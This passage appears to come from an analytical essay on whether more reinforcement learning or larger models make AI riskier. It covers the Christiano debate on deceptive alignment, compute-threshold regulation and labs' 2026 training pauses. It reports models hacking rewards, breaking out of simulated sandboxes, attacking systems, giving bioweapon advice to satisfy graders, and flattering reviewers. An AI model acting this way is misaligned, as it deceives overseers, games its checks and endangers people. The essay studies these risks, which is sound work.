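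Wu and colleagues describe process rewards as common in training language-model agents by 2026, alongside outcome rewards. This is evidence that developers score steps, as *MultiAgent-OPD* does with searches, but not that they have stopped rewarding results. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the models of 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for any property so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind resistant bacteria. Their advice against using MONA looks less secure after OpenAI found that cheating had grown more common during its own training runs.

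## At equal ability, is a larger model or more reinforcement learning the greater risk?

A developer worried about cheating could do less reinforcement learning and make up for the lost ability with a larger model. In 2023 Christiano and his critic disagreed about whether that would be an improvement.

Suppose a small model trained only to imitate people scores 30 on a test of ability, and a model ten times its size, trained the same way, scores 60. Reinforcement learning then raises the small model's score to 60. Christiano and his critic disagreed about which of the two systems that score 60 is the greater risk. Testing the small model before and after reinforcement learning can't settle this, because the training also doubled its score, and a more capable system can do more harm however it got its ability.

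### Where the 2023 exchange stopped

Christiano preferred the small model if its reinforcement learning used process-based reward, because he thought the risk of deceptive alignment depended on the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end. He agreed that using neither large models nor reinforcement learning, and accepting weaker AI, would be safer still. But he thought the main purpose of technical work was to reduce how much people have to give up under a safety policy.

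The critic weakly disagreed. Changing the objective seemed to them more likely to cause problems than scaling up a model that imitates people, though they didn't think problems were particularly likely in either case. They also thought a model that optimized only for its overseer's immediate judgement would be safe enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, but didn't know how short its time horizon would need to be.

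Christiano said he would quickly change his mind if there were some indication that process-based reinforcement learning increases the risk of deceptive alignment at a fixed level of capability.

Another drawback of a large model trained only by imitation is that a later round of reinforcement learning could probably take it well beyond its existing level of ability.

The amount of reinforcement learning may also be the wrong measure of risk. A useful agent has to plan and to know roughly what it can do, and a developer who avoids reinforcement learning must teach those skills another way. The developer can more easily do without training that adds danger but little usefulness, such as rewarding strategies that people would never think of, or using a faulty score that the model often exploits. On this view, risk depends mainly on how far training can stray from what its designers intended.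 Predicting human text leaves little room for that, while searching every possible program for the highest score leaves a great deal. MuZero falls in between, because the game limits what it can learn even though nobody can predict its moves. But a training method with enough guidance to work well can still find plans that nobody imagined.

### A readable small model or an opaque large one

Brandes, who wrote *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, had a similar argument with a machine-learning researcher in the comments. The researcher agreed that adding reinforcement learning to a model makes it riskier, and expected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to be riskier than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But if two systems had the same test results, the researcher would worry more about one that did all its reasoning inside the network than about a weaker text generator that had learned to reason in writing.

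The researcher's example was modular addition, where 6 + 2 mod 5 is 3 because 8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. A developer trains a large model on questions and answers until it can give the answer directly. A small model can't learn to do this, so the developer has it work step by step and rewards the whole chain of thought when the answer is right. Suppose the two models end up equally accurate. The small model couldn't answer directly before, so it probably isn't solving the problems internally and making up the working afterwards. The developer can plant errors in the working to see whether the answers get worse, or paraphrase it to disrupt any code hidden in the wording. If someone enters a negative number, which neither model was trained on, the small model's working will probably show how it is trying to adapt.

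This is a good argument for arithmetic, where the written steps can contain everything that matters. It is weaker for judgement, since Bürger and colleagues found that a model's reasoning omitted some influences on its diagnosis even when the model needed to write that reasoning out. Evidence from early reasoning models gives the researcher some support. In one comparison, reinforcement learning improved results even when the reasoning was kept the same length, but much more of the gain came from readable chains of thought that were about 30 times longer.

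Brandes replied that it was wrong to hold ability fixed. Brandes argued that developers should first make sure they stay below a dangerous level of ability, and only then ask which way of reaching a permitted level is more transparent and easier to control. Brandes accepted that systems without open-ended reinforcement learning would be much weaker, and called this "a feature, not a bug". A developer could still put a simple language model in a scaffold and have it reason in writing.

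The researcher doubted that this would be enough to stop developers from building bigger models. OpenAI built GPT-4 even though prompting GPT-3.5 to reason step by step had improved its scores. But the researcher thought the success of o1 and its successors was already discouraging work on GPT-5, and hoped that small models trained to reason might remove the incentive to build much larger ones.

That hope has not held up well. OpenAI built GPT-5, and the developers of Kimi K3 also chose to make their model larger. Developers use both reinforcement learning and larger models, so in practice the small model's advantage in readability comes with more ability than before. I think this strengthens Brandes's objection as a guide to policy, although it doesn't answer the narrower question of which of two equally capable systems is riskier.

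### What the experiments vary

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closest to testing reinforcement learning at a fixed model size. The company trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model acts and earns reward. In each environment, either a model had already cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found a way to cheat.

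Anthropic then tested the model in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents, with another language model simulating the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to others. It would tamper with its own reward function, and would give advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

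This behaviour therefore did not require a larger model. But the public models had also been through reinforcement learning, so the amount of reinforcement learning can't fully explain the difference. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the quality of the tasks, and also found that training environments designed to teach good behaviour substantially reduced cheating.

The experiment doesn't meet Christiano's condition for changing his mind, because it measured how willing a model was to do harm for a high score, not whether the model was hiding a different goal. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that Redwood Research likewise described the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme.

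A smaller episode is more relevant to process-based reward. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic rolled the training run back three days, changed the environments and resumed. The model seems to have been learning to please a judge, which process-based reward could also teach. Because the model flattered the grader openly, the episode is only slight evidence about deceptive alignment.

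Comparing successive models can't separate the effect of size from that of reinforcement learning, because too much changes at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, with surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to both work on pre-training and more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. The result shows that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more, but they may also be better at recognising bait.

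The March 2026 study examined both size and reinforcement learning, but it measured models' control over their written reasoning, which is only one part of deception. OpenAI's November study also made the March finding about reinforcement learning less clear. None of these experiments compares a small model trained by process-based reward with an equally capable large model trained by imitation. The evidence that flawed rewards cause harm at a fixed model size is much better than any evidence about size alone, but this is partly because developers have studied rewards' effects more directly.

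### Lines that a government could enforce

Christiano also objected to "no reinforcement learning" as a rule because it would be hard to police. Developers could still select for high scores in other ways, such as training a model to imitate its own best attempts. To prevent this, regulators would have to watch every use of AI closely, not just training runs. He thought "no big models" would be much easier to enforce, and he wasn't convinced that banning reinforcement learning would do much to prevent deceptive alignment.

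Researchers also use the term "reinforcement learning" in different ways. Some mean a particular family of training methods, while others mean almost any problem in which a system should act to score well. A law that used the term without defining it would be open to dispute about what it covered.

Cohen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by basing their proposed ban on what a system does. They would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting. They claim that nobody yet knows how to make such an agent safe, not that every one would be harmful, and Cohen would relax the rules as the science improved.

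Cohen explained to the Center for AI Policy how this might work. Regulators would list the abilities that an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate what resources and training would produce them. Computing power would be a crude stand-in for ability. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt. He accepted that the ban would also stop some harmless systems. Other countries would have to sign treaties and let their compliance be verified, or lose access to the necessary hardware.

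The proposals differ most on the systems that Christiano and his critic were comparing.

| System | No reinforcement learning | No big models | Ban on capable long-term planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, process-based reward | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Small model, long-horizon reward for results | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if too weak to escape control |
| Large model, imitation only | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
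| Large model, process-based reward | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Large model, long-horizon reward for results | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Process-based reward is the unclear case because it doesn't depend on later results, but the overseer may still approve actions that seem best for a long-term goal.

Existing rules are closer to a limit on size. As Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

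6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well over the threshold. A developer that crosses it has to meet obligations such as providing technical documentation, but may still build the model.

The EU threshold counts all the computation used to train a model, whether the model was imitating text or earning rewards. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump repealed, also relied heavily on training computation.

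Osogami objects that thresholds on training compute miss ability that comes from compute used after training. Christiano's scheme gets much of its ability that way, so a limit on training compute would encourage developers to build systems like his. But it would also let them train a small model on results and then run it with a huge amount of compute.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take by itself, however its developers built it. If experience shows that runs of 100 actions carry very little risk, regulators might allow 101. This restricts long runs directly, but limiting each agent separately would not be enough for groups. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed work to one another, and a group that does this could continue a plan after any single agent reached its limit.

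All these rules would need governments to cooperate, or at least to decide that a ban was in their own interest. Christiano's critic had argued that rich countries already forgo large economic gains, such as those from open borders, because they fear the consequences. Another participant replied that the gains from AI could be much larger. Open borders might double the world economy once over several decades, whereas standard economic models suggest that advanced AI could multiply an economy by ten or more within a decade. A single country that refused to join a ban could then overtake the rest. The critic thought it would be rational for a country to avoid AI with even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, whatever other countries did. That reasoning holds for the country's own AI, but its ban would not protect it from a system built elsewhere.

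### What developers paused in 2026

Developers set themselves some limits after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later update.

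Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had frozen all changes to its environments for about a month in April, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During that freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. By 31 August most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review.

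*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the two pauses, notes that neither company stopped completely and considers Anthropic's pause in training more important than its pause in cybersecurity tests. Both pauses were voluntary. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control, but weakened that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

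The companies' choices are only indirect evidence about which kind of training produces the more dangerous model. A model learning to predict text takes no actions, but in reinforcement learning a capable model may act many thousands of times, often with tools. OpenAI had already ranked reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of frontier models among its riskiest work, because both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools and networks. So its concern was partly about what a model might do during training. Anthropic's findings about flawed environments are better evidence that reinforcement learning can also make the finished model more dangerous.

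OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this standard "an aspirational north star". According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second employee writes a report looking for holes in the argument, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

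By November, OpenAI's precautions covered more than reinforcement learning. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, and says frontier training should happen without live internet access.

In December, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on thresholds of ability and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company would use perplexity as one measure and wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. Larger models generally have lower perplexity, so this rule would be closer to Christiano's limit on model size than to a ban on reinforcement learning. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would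 be and how a developer would pass the check.
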